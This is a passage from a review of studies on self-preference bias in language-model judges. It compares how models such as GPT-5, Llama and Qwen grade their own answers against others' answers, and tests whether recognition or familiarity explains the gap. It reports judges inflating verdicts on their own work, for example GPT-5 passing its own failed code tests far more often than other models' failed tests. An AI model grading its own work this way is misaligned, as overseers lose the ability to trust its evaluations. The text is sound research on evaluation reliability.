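An excess over the baseline still doesn't show that authorship matters. Suppose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is C, but a model answers B because it has a fact wrong. When it later judges the question, the same error leads it to vote for B, but gives it no reason to vote for another model's wrong answer, D. This produces an excess, even though the judge would have voted for B whoever wrote it. The same effect might also explain why the excess grows with model size, since a large model probably gives the same wrong answer consistently, while a small one guesses more often.

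To check whether shared mistakes explain the excess, Roytburg and colleagues kept only those answers by other models that were wrong in the same way as the judge's. Averaged over the mathematics, MMLU and programming tasks, three of the eleven judges still showed a clear excess: 13.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B. The other eight had an excess at or below zero. With all wrong answers included, the excess for Qwen2.5-72B in this check was 12.8 points, so shared mistakes seem to account for part of it.

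The team considers these results consistent with its main findings. This is true for the judges with the largest excess, but three others went from slightly above zero to below it. The exact sizes are uncertain because the check's averages for all wrong answers do not match those in the main results. What counts as the same wrong answer is also less clear for a program than for a multiple-choice question. Even when two models choose the same wrong letter, the judge's own explanation may follow the reasoning that misled it the first time.

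The baseline could also remove too much. If a judge likes text that resembles its own, and other models write similarly, it will favour their answers too, and the subtraction will hide this preference. Leaving out models from the judge's own family made little difference to the results, but models from different companies can also write alike.

### One criterion at a time

Pombal and colleagues had twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade answers against rubrics, one criterion at a time. On two of their benchmarks, a program determines the correct verdict. One is IFEval, which has 541 prompts with instructions such as avoiding commas. The other is LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. They used 177 of its problems and turned each of 5,685 tests into a criterion.

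They first calculate how often a judge overestimates a model, meaning the share of failed criteria that it marks as met. They then compare the judge's treatment of itself with its treatment of others:

ratio = overestimation of its own answers / average overestimation of unrelated models' answers.

A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. Models from the judge's own family do not count as unrelated.

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but most were only slightly above it and only two were statistically significant. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, but this is based on 7 wrongly passed criteria out of 32, and the 95% interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53. Very lenient judges could not have had ratios much above 1. Gemma 3 4B passed 95.8% of the criteria that unrelated models had failed, so its ratio would have been only 1.04 even if it had passed every criterion it had itself failed.

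The ratios on LiveCodeBench vary far more. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed if the code was its own. The table shows this ratio with the two rates used to calculate it. The last column estimates how many points, out of 100, the extra leniency adds to the judge's own score. The estimate is the gap between the two rates multiplied by the share of all tests that the judge's code failed.

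| Judge on LiveCodeBench | Own failed tests it passes | Unrelated models' failed tests it passes | Ratio | Points added to its own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 2.1 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 | 2.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | −0.2 |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 let through the same share of their own failures, but GPT-5's ratio is much higher because it catches nearly all of the other models' failures. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its code failed so few tests that the favouritism adds only about two points to its score. Llama 4 Maverick, with a ratio of 1.34, gains more than three times as much. The ratio is useful for detecting unequal treatment, but it is a bad measure of how far a ranking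 would shift.

GPT-5's failures may be subtler than those of weaker models, and harder for any judge to catch. Pombal and colleagues found that this is generally true of strong models, and they corrected for it in two ways. First, they grouped the answers by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them. In the three groups that were hardest to judge, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15. In the next, easier group, it was zero because GPT-5 passed none of its own failures. Second, they compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B.

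Difficulty therefore accounts for part of GPT-5's ratio, but most of it remains. Repeated mistakes could still be the cause, since if GPT-5 misread the problem when it wrote the code, it may misread it again when it checks the code. Two programs can also fail the same test for different reasons. Roytburg and colleagues tried to match the errors themselves, but Pombal and colleagues did not.

### When there is no answer key

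Open-ended questions have no answer key, so other judges have to stand in for one. *Beyond the Surface*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one above, uses a panel of models. As Roytburg and colleagues describe the method, three outside models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) decide by majority vote which answer in each pair is better. A judge's bias is the share of pairs in which it prefers its own answer, minus the share in which the panel prefers that answer. If the judge prefers its own answers in 70% of pairs and the panel prefers them in 55%, the bias is 15 percentage points.

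The panel members do not judge their own answers, so they cannot favour themselves. They can still share a preference for longer answers or a certain tone, which would make a judge without that preference look biased. When Roytburg and colleagues reused this panel, pairs of members showed moderate agreement, with coefficients of 0.60 to 0.68.

The baseline changes which judges seem most biased towards their own answers on these tasks. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B gave its own inferior answers an average vote of 49.8%, the highest of eight judges. Its excess over the baseline was −0.2 points, which suggests that it was guessing. Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest average vote, 22.3%, but the second-highest excess, 11.9 points.

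On the news summaries from the study by Panickssery and colleagues, the excess is negative. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 supported their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less than other models' inferior summaries. This need not mean that they dislike their own writing, because the summaries labelled inferior may still have differed in quality. GPT-5 assigned those labels only by comparing each summary with a reference summary. The substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3, and may have been better than GPT-4's even though they were also judged inferior. The raw rates show little favouritism either, as the two judges gave their own inferior summaries average votes of 47% to 50%, about what guessing would produce.

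HealthBench's criteria for medical answers are partly subjective, so Pombal and colleagues treated the majority verdict of five of their judges as correct. GPT-5 again favoured itself, passing 8.3% of the criteria its own answers had failed and 5.4% of those that unrelated models' answers had failed, a ratio of 1.54. Some judges were harsher on their own answers, with ratios of 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.80 for Llama 4 Scout and 0.90 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

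Several of these results depend on which models each judge is compared with and which judges set the standard. When Pombal and colleagues compared each judge only with models of similar quality, Claude Haiku 4.5's ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.13, so it now appeared to favour itself, and GPT-5's fell to 1.38. GPT-oss-120B had a ratio of exactly 1.00 when it was one of the five judges that set the standard, and 1.26 when its family was removed from the panel. A judge on the panel will seem to make fewer mistakes because its own verdicts help set the standard.

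To see the effect on a leaderboard, the team compared the score that each judge gave each model with the panel's score, after subtracting the judge's general leniency. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 too many. Four points could change the order of leading models. But Gemma 3 4B was generally inaccurate, and gave GPT-5 12.5 points too few. Llama 4 Scout gave itself 2.6 points too many, even though its ratio was 0.80. The two measures can disagree because the ratio counts only criteria that a judge wrongly decides in a model's favour, while the score also reflects wrong decisions against the model and the weight of each criterion.

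### The same answer, ranked by eight judges

Ansari and colleagues compare how different judges rank the same medical answer, so they don't need to know the correct verdict. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher, out of eight, than the other seven judges did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The published averages imply that the other judges ranked Sol's answers about 4.7 on average, while Sol ranked them about 1.7.

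Claude Opus 5 shows a bias of only 0.97 places, but the other judges already ranked its answers at about 2.0 on average, so it could have raised them by only about one place. Its small bias therefore doesn't show that it is a fairer judge than Sol.

The average of 1.22 is also slightly too high as a measure of how far a judge promotes its own answer, because each outside judge pushes the other answers down when it moves its own up. If all eight judges promoted themselves equally, each would raise its own answer by about 1.07 places, and the rest of the gap would come from the other judges' bias.

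GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them above 93.7% of their competitors. This could happen if Terra scores all answers strictly. Ansari and colleagues rely on ranks because they remove differences in strictness between judges.

The effect averaged 1.26 places in a sample of 100 questions judged without the five grading criteria in the prompt, so the criteria did not cause it. It was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, when the models ranked whole consultations with a simulated patient.

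None of this shows that the preference was harmful. The physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, so Sol could still be right about its own answers and the other seven judges wrong. But that is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because each of the eight judges favours its own answers.

### Accepting a correction

A judge that overrates its own text might also resist changes to it. Guey and Bougault (2026) looked for this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* and did not find it. They had four mid-tier models write answers to IFEval prompts and kept 85 drafts that broke an instruction. For each draft, they found one small edit that, according to IFEval's checking program, fixed a fault without breaking anything else. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a model from another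 family judged the same edit in a new conversation.

Authors rejected 15.3% of these valid corrections, and the outsiders rejected 20.4%. The difference is −5.1 points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7), where a positive number would mean that authors are more resistant. In 38 of the authors' 39 rejections, the stated reason was a supposed flaw in the edit, such as a broken rhyme. In the other, it was a preference for the original. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, and another language model sorted them.

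The main weakness is the choice of outsiders, which varied greatly in strictness. Llama-3.3-70B rejected 15.4% of the corrections to its own drafts, while outsiders rejected 43.6% of the same corrections. Authors' rejection rates were similar in all four families, between 13.7% and 17.5%. Comparing authors with strict outsiders may therefore have hidden some of the authors' resistance to correction. Guey and Bougault accept that they cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. They chose mid-tier models because the strongest ones make too few mistakes on IFEval, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

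### Why the task matters

Self-preference seems to be weakest where a judge can check the work, as it can with a sum, and strongest where it must rely on taste, as when it chooses the more helpful of two polite replies. In the re-analysis by Roytburg and colleagues, the baseline removed an average of almost 99% of the harmful rate on the mathematics problems, and about 87% on code, 83% on translation, 79% on general requests and 68% on questions about common misconceptions.

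MMLU does not fit this pattern, since every question has a definite answer and yet most judges still showed excess self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that judges favour a persuasive style of explanation they learned in post-training. It seems at least as likely that judges are repeating their own mistakes, because they can check a factual answer against little except their memory, which produced the wrong answer.

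Self-preference also depends on the format of the evaluation. Pombal and colleagues had their open-weight judges assess the same IFEval answers in several ways, and self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparison than when judges assessed separate criteria or gave a direct score. They suggest that a judge can identify its own answer more easily when it sees another alongside it.

A ranking that allows no ties can magnify a slight preference. In the medical study, five of the models had average total scores between 20.4 and 21.7 out of 25, but the judges still had to rank them, so a slight preference could move an answer several places. In the correction experiment, by contrast, the model sees one specific edit and can accept it without deciding whether its draft was good.

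On HealthBench, judges favoured their own answers more on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about following instructions, although the estimates for individual topics are imprecise. On code, the ratio was 0.9 for the shortest quarter of a judge's answers and 5.3 for the longest, perhaps because longer programs are harder to check.

The studies also used different models, so some of the differences between tasks may be differences between judges. But when Pombal and colleagues tested the same twelve judges on three benchmarks, the judges' ranking by self-preference still changed from one benchmark to another. Qwen 3 235B had one of the highest ratios on IFEval, at 1.30, and the lowest on code, at 0.83. Llama 4 Maverick favoured its own answers on code but was the harshest of the twelve on its own answers in medicine. Developers therefore have to test a judge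 for bias on the task they will use it for.

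## Do judges prefer their own text because they recognise it or because it is familiar?

Both explanations have some support, but neither fits all the evidence. On questions with right and wrong answers, a third cause may matter as much: the judge would still give the same answer it gave when it wrote the text.

Panickssery and colleagues propose that judges favour their own text because they recognise it as theirs. Wataoka and colleagues instead attribute the preference to familiarity, meaning that judges favour text with low perplexity for them, as their own text usually has.

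Suppose a judge compares its own answer with another model's, and the two are equally good and equally predictable to it. If only familiarity matters, the judge will show no preference. If recognition matters, it will still prefer its own answer, provided it can identify it. Now suppose another model writes an answer that the judge finds very predictable but does not recognise as its own. The judge will favour that answer if familiarity matters, but not if only recognition does.

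Recognition and familiarity are hard to separate. A judge might recognise its own text by how predictable it finds it, and favour the text because of that recognition. Rewording an answer to hide its author also tends to make it less predictable to that author, so a weaker preference after rewording could have either cause.

### Training judges to recognise their own summaries

If judges favour their own text because they recognise it, a judge that becomes better at recognising its text should also favour it more. Panickssery and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 further training on the news summaries. In the same format as the paired test, each model learned to answer "1" or "2" to identify the summary it had written. They trained on 500 articles and tested on another 500, and also trained versions on only 2 or 10 examples.

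Recognition rose above 90% with the full training set, and preference rose with it. Across models, average confidence that their own summaries were better rose roughly linearly with average confidence in recognising them. Training on one of the two news datasets had the same effect on the other, so the models had not just memorised particular articles.

Training might have changed the judges' preferences in ways unrelated to recognition, such as by making them more decisive. The team therefore trained other versions on five control tasks: picking the longer summary, picking the one with more vowels, picking the more readable one, always answering "1", and answering at random. These versions showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference as the versions trained on recognition.

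This result means that no control version had much more self-preference than its level of recognition would predict. It does not mean that learning to count vowels makes a judge favour itself. If training of any kind made judges favour their own text, the control versions should have shown strong preference with weak recognition, and their points would have been above the line. The controls are therefore evidence against a side effect that changes preference alone.

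The control tasks do not exclude a cause that changes recognition and preference together, such as habit. The recognition and quality prompts are almost identical. Both show an article and two summaries and ask for "1" or "2". A model that has learned to pick its own summary in this layout might keep doing so when the question changes to quality. Preference would then rise with recognition, even if the model never reasoned from "I wrote this" to "this is better". None of the control tasks tests for this, because none rewards picking a particular author's text. A judge trained to pick the human summary would be a useful control. If it also rated human summaries as better, habit would be the likely explanation.

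A newer experiment partly answers this objection. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) trained three open models of 8 to 30 billion parameters to recognise their own replies in general conversation. When the models then judged which of two replies was better, they picked their own a median of 25 percentage points more often. When they judged whether a single reply met their standards, the median rise was only 7 points. The larger effect in paired comparisons fits the habit explanation, although single-text scores also vary less in general. But the training could also raise a model's preference for its own answers on AlpacaEval, where the judge ranks answers by many models to each of 805 instructions. Habit is a weaker explanation there because the task is much less like the training.

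Neither experiment shows how much recognition contributes to self-preference in a judge without such training. The news summaries are also doubtful evidence of self-preference, because Roytburg and colleagues found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 supported their own inferior summaries less than other models' inferior ones.

### Does preference lead to recognition?

The cause could also run the other way if, as Davidson and colleagues suggested, a judge claims whichever text it considers better. Panickssery and colleagues tested a version of this, in which the trained models recognise their summaries because those summaries really are better. They had judges compare summaries by the trained models with summaries by the original ones. The average preference for the trained models' summaries was 0.46, slightly below the 0.5 that would mean no preference. It was above 0.51 in only 22% of the combinations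 of judge and dataset. The team left out some trained models whose writing had broken down, such as those whose summaries contained only the characters "1" and "2".

So training did not improve the summaries. But the test measures their actual quality, and a judge can use its own opinion of quality as a clue to authorship even if that opinion is wrong. A judge that likes its own plain style could pick the plainer summary both when asked which is better and when asked which it wrote.

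The results for individual pairs of summaries suggest that something like this happens. The team measured how closely a judge's confidence that it wrote a summary followed its confidence that the summary was better, using Kendall's τ, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. On the XSUM dataset, τ rose from 0.41 to 0.74 for GPT-3.5 after full training. For Llama 2, τ fell from 0.73 to 0.58, although training had greatly improved its ability to recognise its own summaries. Before training, Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of the GPT models, yet its answers about authorship and quality agreed closely. The agreement therefore doesn't require correct answers about authorship. Both answers may come from one impression of which summary is better.

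St. Amand and colleagues found the same link in a larger set of models. They compared how accurately each model picked out its own text from a pair with how often it called that text better. Depending on the type of text, differences in preference accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in recognition. Models almost always recognised their own text when the other text came from a model that people rate much lower, but did worse than chance when it came from a much better one. The explanation by Davidson and colleagues predicts this pattern.

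Models still seem to have some ability to recognise their own text when neither text is better. The team estimated how often each model would identify its own text when the other came from an equally rated model. In paired tests with the texts in the user's message, 21 of 23 estimates were above 50%, 17 of them clearly. However, people's overall ratings of a model are only a rough guide to the quality of any one text.

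Panickssery and colleagues do not claim to have proved that recognition causes preference, which they say would require tools for inspecting a model's internal workings that did not yet exist. They also point out that adding controls has limits, because a feature such as length may be how a judge recognises its own text rather than a rival explanation. Their experiment concerns a model's general ability to recognise its own text, and leaves open whether a judge prefers a particular text because it has recognised it. To test this, they suggest rewording texts so that the judge no longer recognises them.

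### Comparing judges and people at equal perplexity

Wataoka and colleagues used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. They measured a judge's self-preference as

bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people preferred that one).

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. This difference gives GPT-4 a score of 0.52, the highest of the eight judges. Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b, two early open models, also clearly favoured their own answers. The other five scored nearer zero, and three of those scores were slightly negative. GPT-4's score probably overstates its favouritism. People preferred its answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 comparisons, so the other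 278 may include many close calls on which any judge would often disagree with people.

To look for a cause, the team calculated each judge's perplexity on both answers and took the difference. They then grouped the comparisons by this difference and, within each group, compared how often the judge and people chose answer A. The human choices serve as a baseline because predictable answers may also be better. If people choose the more predictable answer 60% of the time and the judge chooses it 75% of the time, the extra 15 points are hard to attribute to quality.

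The analysis covered only six judges, because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Four of the six (both Vicuna models, Koala and oasst-pythia-12b) favoured the more predictable (lower-perplexity) answer more strongly than people did. The exceptions were dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b. At the same difference in perplexity, the other four judges chose an answer about as often whether it was their own or another model's. All six judges also found their own answers more predictable on average, as the familiarity hypothesis requires.

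Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured predictable answers more than people did. The Chatbot Arena data contained none of these models' own answers, so self-recognition can't explain this preference.

This is good evidence that familiarity affects verdicts, but weaker evidence that it is the main cause of self-preference. The bias score for oasst-pythia-12b was slightly negative, even though its verdicts favoured predictable answers and its own answers were more predictable to it. The analysis omits GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference. The four judges that fit the hypothesis were weak models, and might have recognised their own text too poorly for recognition to have any effect.

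Wataoka and colleagues suggest that text may also have high perplexity because the judge knows little about its subject, so a low rating might reflect poor understanding more than a preference for familiar styles. In the cases they examined, however, GPT-4 and the voters usually disagreed about style, such as whether an answer should open with a caveat, and seldom about facts.

### Testing both explanations on the same judges

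Pombal and colleagues tested both explanations with their nine open-weight judges. They again used the leniency ratio, where 1 means that a judge treats its own answers like those of unrelated models. They sorted all the answers that a judge assessed into four equal bands by perplexity. They also asked each judge whether it had written each answer, and split the judge's own answers by its reply.

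| Benchmark | Ratio in the lowest-perplexity band | Ratio for own answers the judge recognised | Ratio for own answers it did not recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

If familiarity explained all self-preference, the ratio should be close to 1 among answers of similar perplexity. Among highly predictable answers, the ratio on code was 1.48 (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61), so judges still favoured their own programs. They showed little remaining preference for their own answers on HealthBench and none on IFEval. The other perplexity bands are of little use because they contain few of a judge's own answers. In the third band on code, for example, the ratio was 17.63, with an interval from 0 to 44.

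The bands are also wide. The lowest contains a quarter of all answers, and a judge's own programs could still be the most predictable ones within it. Familiarity may therefore account for part of the 1.48.

Splitting the results by whether judges recognised their own text shows a sharper difference. On code, judges were 88% more likely to mark a failed test as passed when they recognised the program as their own than when an unrelated model had written it. When they did not recognise their own program, they were 28% less likely to do so. A judge that just preferred familiar text would not be harsher on its own unrecognised work than on an unrelated model's. On medical answers, though, judges showed almost no favour to those they recognised, and on IFEval the ratios for recognised and unrecognised text have overlapping intervals.

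Even on code, recognition might not be the cause. A judge that thinks a program works may be more likely both to claim the program as its own and to say it passes its tests. Its opinion of the program's quality would then produce the gap between 1.88 and 0.72. To rule this out, an experimenter has to change how recognisable a text is while keeping its quality the same.

### Replacing two words

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) studies self-preference using QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Each model chose an option and gave a short reason. A judge then compared its own answer with a rival's, in both orders. Mahbub and Feng kept the pairs in which exactly one option was right and the judge gave the same verdict both times. They focused on pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong. Across these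 pairs, judges tended to prefer the answers they said they had written (a correlation of 0.63).

An outside model, Llama-3.3-70B, then replaced two words in the judge's reason with synonyms. The five main judges, which ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to DeepSeek-V3, became worse at recognising their own answers and more likely to choose the rival's correct answer. The table gives the figures for four other judges.

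| Judge | Correct verdicts when its own answer is wrong, before and after the edit | Own answers it recognises, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

The edit could have lowered the judge's preference for its own answer by making that answer worse, so Mahbub and Feng checked for this. They showed the same edited answers to judges that had written neither answer in the pair, and those judges' preferences changed much less. OpenAI's o3, used in place of human raters, judged that quality had changed little. Thirty paid annotators also compared 500 answers with their edited versions, with five people rating each pair, and showed no detectable preference for the originals.

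The edit therefore affects the judge that wrote the answer differently from other judges, but familiarity would predict this too. The model that wrote the answer probably chose the original word because it gave that word a high probability, so substituting a synonym lowers the text's predictability more for that model than for others. Mahbub and Feng chose small edits for a related reason. Some AI-text detectors make small changes to a text and measure how much less predictable it becomes for a given model, because the drop is usually larger for the model that wrote it.

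The drop in recognition also seems too small to explain all of the improvement. Mistral's share of correct verdicts rose by 6.7 points, while its recognition fell by 1.2 points. It had recognised only 8% of its own answers before the edit, so its recognition could not fall much further. The two measures may not cover the same pairs, and a judge can become less confident about authorship without changing its answer, but the figures give little reason to think that the edit worked mainly by reducing explicit recognition.

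Code gives clearer evidence that preference can change while recognition stays the same. Mahbub and Feng had another model restyle faulty programs by Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B without changing what the programs did. When Llama-3.3-70B compared its own faulty programs with correct ones by GPT-3.5 Turbo, restyling raised its share of correct verdicts from 23% to 55%, while its recognition rate stayed at about 14%. In Llama-3.1-70B's comparisons with Mistral 7B, recognition rose from 33% to 56% and the share of correct verdicts did not change. These subsets are small (the GPT-3.5 percentages imply about 22 pairs), and on average restyling lowered recognition and improved the verdicts. It may have improved them by making the code less familiar or the fault easier to see.

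The edits also led judges to reject some of their own correct answers. When Mahbub and Feng included the pairs in which the judge's own answer was right, overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

### Why a full paraphrase brings the preference back

If replacing two words with synonyms reduces self-preference, removing every difference in style should reduce it further. Mahbub and Feng had each judge rewrite the rival's answer in its own words, so that both answers had the judge's style. The judge should then have been unable to recognise its own answer by style, and the rival's answer should have been about as familiar to it as its own. Both the recognition and familiarity hypotheses predict less self-preference in this case.

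Instead, harmful self-preference increased, and judges became better at identifying their original answers. Suppose the question is why a character left his village. The judge answered that he was looking for his brother, and the rival answered, correctly, that he was in debt. After the rewriting, both answers sound like the judge, but only the one about the brother gives the reason the judge believes. The judge therefore picks that answer as correct, and can also identify it as its own because it is what the judge would have said. Mahbub and Feng call this shared belief.

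Recognition of this kind does not have to cause favour. The judge's belief about the story can separately lead it to identify an answer as its own and to prefer that answer. The two will then be correlated even if the judge gives no weight to authorship. Familiarity has a similar problem, since a judge that believes there is a brother will also find an answer about the brother easier to predict. An experimenter could find that the judge favours answers with low perplexity when it is only agreeing with what they say.

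The paraphrase might also have damaged the rival's answer, since a judge that thinks an answer is wrong may restate its argument badly. Human annotators mainly checked the synonym edits, so they may have missed this. Such damage would help explain why the judge's preference for its own answer increased instead of staying the same.

Mahbub and Feng then tested whether belief or style had more influence on a judge's choice. They paired the judge's original wrong answer with an explanation written by the rival, and the rival's correct answer with an explanation written by the judge. The three stronger judges, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, became more likely to choose the rival's answer when their own explanation supported it. The two smaller models tended to keep their original answer. Style can therefore sometimes outweigh belief in a strong judge. But strong models also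 tend to write more convincing explanations, and Mahbub and Feng acknowledge that they did not control for persuasiveness, tone or length.

Roytburg and colleagues applied their baseline to the same kind of test with three of these judges. Qwen2.5-7B supported its own wrong answers 6.5 points less than other models' wrong answers, and Llama-3.1-8B supported its own 7.6 points less. Llama 4 Scout supported its own 6.5 points more. The two smaller judges may therefore have had no self-preference for recognition or familiarity to explain.

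### How far each hypothesis stands

Training experiments make it likely that recognition can increase self-preference, but they do not show that it usually does, because an ordinary judge has not been trained to recognise its own text and does so less well. The best evidence from untrained judges is the split on code, where the judge's opinion of the code's quality could explain both the recognition and the preference. A more direct test would keep the text the same and change only the judge's belief about who wrote it, for example by using the internal direction that Ackerman and Panickssery found for claims of authorship. A simpler version of this test changes the author label. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that judges score an identical text differently depending on its stated author, which familiarity cannot explain. However, Ansari and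 colleagues found slightly less self-preference when they revealed who had written each answer.

There is good evidence that familiarity influences verdicts, at least in older open models, and it may be enough to explain mild self-preference where answers differ mainly in style. If so, judges should also favour text by similar models, which *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines using judges that never score their own output. Familiarity does not seem to be enough to explain self-preference on code. The explanation is also untested on the models with the largest bias, GPT-4 in the Chatbot Arena study and GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench, because neither study could measure their perplexity.

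The paraphrase experiment limits how much either hypothesis can explain on questions with a definite answer. Hiding the style of a judge's own answers may stop the judge from favouring them as familiar, but it will still tend to approve a mistake that it would make again. That tendency can't be removed completely without separating the judge's verdicts from its beliefs about what is true, which it needs to assess anyone's work.

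## What changes when a judge is told, or can infer, that the work is its own?

Judges tend to score work higher when it is labeled as their own, though the increase is usually small. They can be much more lenient when the work appears in the conversation as their own earlier reply, especially if they actually have just written it.

When a judge recognises its own work by its style, an experimenter can't remove that cue without rewriting the text. But the experimenter can attach a true label, a false one or none, or move an answer from the user's message to the judge's own turn, without changing a word of the answer. A change in the verdict can't then be due to the answer's quality.

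### Swapping the names on two summaries

Panickssery and colleagues tried this with their news summaries. They followed each summary in a pair with a bracketed note naming its source, then asked the judge which summary it preferred. In a second version, they swapped the notes. The table shows each judge's average confidence that its own summary was better.

| Judge and dataset | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
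|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, XSUM | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN/DailyMail | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2, XSUM | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama 2, CNN/DailyMail | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On XSUM, swapping the labels lowered GPT-4's preference for its own summaries from 0.73 to 0.32, close to the 0.27 expected if it had gone entirely by the labels. GPT-3.5 also switched to the summary labeled as its own, but by a small margin. On CNN/DailyMail, the labels made little difference to either judge. GPT-4's preference for its own summaries there may have been too strong for a label to change, but GPT-3.5 had no such preference and its score still moved by only 0.06.

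Llama 2's preference for its own summaries rose sharply when the summaries had source labels, but it rose equally whether the labels were right or wrong. The names can't explain the increase, so something else about the longer prompt probably changed the model's answers.

A judge that sees a model's name on a text may also be swayed by that model's reputation. It may prefer a summary labelled as GPT-4's because GPT-4 is well regarded, whether or not the judge is GPT-4. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* cites Saraf and colleagues (2025), who put true and false model names on blog posts and showed them to three commercial judges. The Claude label raised scores and the Gemini label lowered them. Claude therefore seemed to favour itself and Gemini to mark itself down, although both could have been applying the same ranking of model names.

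### Labels that name no model

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* avoids this problem by describing work only as the judge's "own selection" or as coming from "another language model". It also avoids model-written text. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 items for a story from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, how far the items depended on one another, and whether the story would be worth telling.

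Every model chose from the same sentences, so the model behind a selection can't be identified by its wording. But the models chose differently enough that a simple program, by comparing each selection with the others, identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

The judges first rated the selections without labels. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores on average, but much of this reflected quality. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also put its selections among the best. After the team adjusted for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's selections, a gap of 0.18 points remained. It disappeared when they left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave most selections one of two neighbouring scores. Such a judge can seem to favour itself because it doesn't mark down its own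 weak selections as other judges do.

The average effect was near zero, but some judges may still favour their own selections while others mark theirs down. When the team allowed the effect to differ between judges, its standard deviation across all ten was 0.41 points.

For the labelled test, the team gave each judge 40 pairs of selections. Each pair contained one of the judge's own selections and one of another model's, which the judge had scored almost equally without labels. The judge saw one selection at a time and rated it three times under each label. Selections averaged about 4.9 when labelled as the judge's own and about 4.5 when labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made them. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points, while the true source made a difference of 0.02 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

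The team compared these ratings with the unlabelled ones to find out whether judges were raising scores for work labelled as their own or lowering scores for work labelled as another model's. Six judges did both. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 clearly raised scores for work labelled as their own, by 0.44 and 0.28 points, but did not clearly lower the rest. GPT-5.5 lowered scores for work labelled as another model's by 0.34 points, but did not clearly raise scores for work labelled as its own. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under either label. Averaged over the ten judges, the self-label raised scores by about 0.15 points and the other-label lowered them by about 0.28, so roughly two-thirds of the gap between the two labels came from lower scores for work labelled as another model's.

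That split is less certain than the total. The unlabelled prompt had no sentence about where the selection came from, and Llama 4 Maverick's results suggest that adding such a sentence can change a score regardless of its content. A neutral label, such as "a selection made earlier", would have been a better baseline.

The team repeated the labelled test with research proposals. The ten models wrote 90 proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not a judge, rewrote them all in one style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the self-label raised the overall score by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. It lowered feasibility by 0.12, which may be because judges treat novelty and feasibility as a trade-off.

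### Telling a model that it is another model

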